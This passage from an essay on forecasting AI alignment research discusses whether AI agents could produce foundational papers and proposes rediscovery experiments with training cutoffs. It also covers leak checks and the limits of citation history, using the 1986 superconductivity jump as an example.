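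People are not used to answering such questions, and their guesses may only reflect how famous a paper is. Navaie recommends Roger Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Here, the test questions could come from cases where the analyst has found a rival's unpublished draft that the experts don't know about.

### From foundational to out of reach for AI

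Even if alignment did depend on a few foundational papers, AI agents, which have done well at quick experiments with a clear score, might still produce the next one. A paper becomes foundational because of what other people later build on it, not because the idea was hard to find, and some foundational ideas are simple.

The best argument for the inference is that foundational work often poses a new problem, so an agent has no score with which to measure its progress. Some evidence also suggests that agents struggle with unfamiliar research. *InquiTree* (2026) tested them on problems drawn from 30 papers and found that they faltered on papers published after their training data ended. Its conclusion that models can't yet advance the frontier of discovery on their own may already be too strong for mathematics. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu,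 Revsine and colleagues (2026) mention that frontier models have contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and to a result on the equations of fluid flow. However, researchers can't check a new way of framing the alignment problem as directly as mathematicians can check a counterexample.

Rediscovery experiments would test the inference more directly. The experimenter trains a model only on text from before an idea appeared, then gives it the problem and sees whether it finds the idea. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on historical text and a check for later text in the training data, which uses questions about 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. Passing the check is evidence against a leak only if the model can recall events from before the cutoff, because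 a model that remembers nothing would also pass.

Leaks matter because a model that remembers an answer can appear to have discovered it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a language model had to pick which of two candidates reinterpreted the existing evidence, in three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. It was right 87% of the time when the episodes were named and 48% when they were disguised, where guessing would give 50%. In one episode, though, it correctly chose Einstein over Lorentz in all 12 disguised trials. Either the disguise failed because the case is so famous, or the model could judge it without recognizing it.

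Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and counted exact matches with results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. They also altered the training data and found that models made more discoveries when more of the facts in it appeared exactly once. A similar experiment on alignment research could train a model without a candidate foundational paper and all the work that descends from it, then check whether the model still proposes the paper's idea.

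Exact matches can't be counted for alignment ideas, so judges would have to compare proposals with the original without knowing where each came from. They would also have to agree beforehand on what was new in the original, because a model trained on text up to 2016, for example, could have read about the 2012 system whose approach the 2017 paper on human preferences followed. The experimenter should include modest papers from the same years for comparison. If the model recovers foundational ideas about as often as modest ones, being foundational does not put an idea out of reach. If it recovers neither, the model may be too weak, since it had less text to learn from than current models.

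### From past progress to what alignment requires

Even a perfect history of alignment would cover only existing work, so it might not show how the field will advance next. Between 1911 and 1973, researchers tried one metal or alloy after another, and the highest known superconducting temperature rose slowly from about 4 to 23 kelvin. It did not rise again until 1986, when Bednorz and Müller reported a ceramic that superconducts above 30 kelvin. Anyone who had studied the field's citations in 1985 could have correctly concluded that it had advanced in small steps, but could not have used them to predict the 1986 discovery.

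The best reply is that people have to forecast from something and fields tend to keep their habits, so without other information it's reasonable to expect the next decade of alignment research to look like the last. But this works only if the remaining problems resemble those already solved, which there are reasons to doubt. Soares expects a jump in AI abilities to break many earlier safety properties. Navaie argues that most AI research shows what a system can do, while alignment research has to show what even an adversary can't make it do. A success rate of 99.9% may not be enough if the remaining 0.1% includes a catastrophe.

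In Navaie's pilot, all four papers on red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none of the six on human feedback and interpretability did. Ten papers are too few to rely on, but if the full study finds the same pattern, much of the progress in the citation record may concern how models behave on average, and the field may have barely started on the harder task of showing how they behave in the worst case.

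Aviation regulators ask for evidence that specific failures will not occur too often, and engineers assemble it one failure at a time, which is closer to the diffuse account than to the concentrated one. The citation record can't show which kind of work alignment still needs.

Repeating old experiments on each new generation of models would help, because the past is a better guide if most results still hold in stronger models. It would also help to ask researchers on both sides to list the parts a solution must have and any existing papers that supply each one. If they cannot name a paper for some part, they cannot use past citations to determine whether it will take one insight or many experiments.
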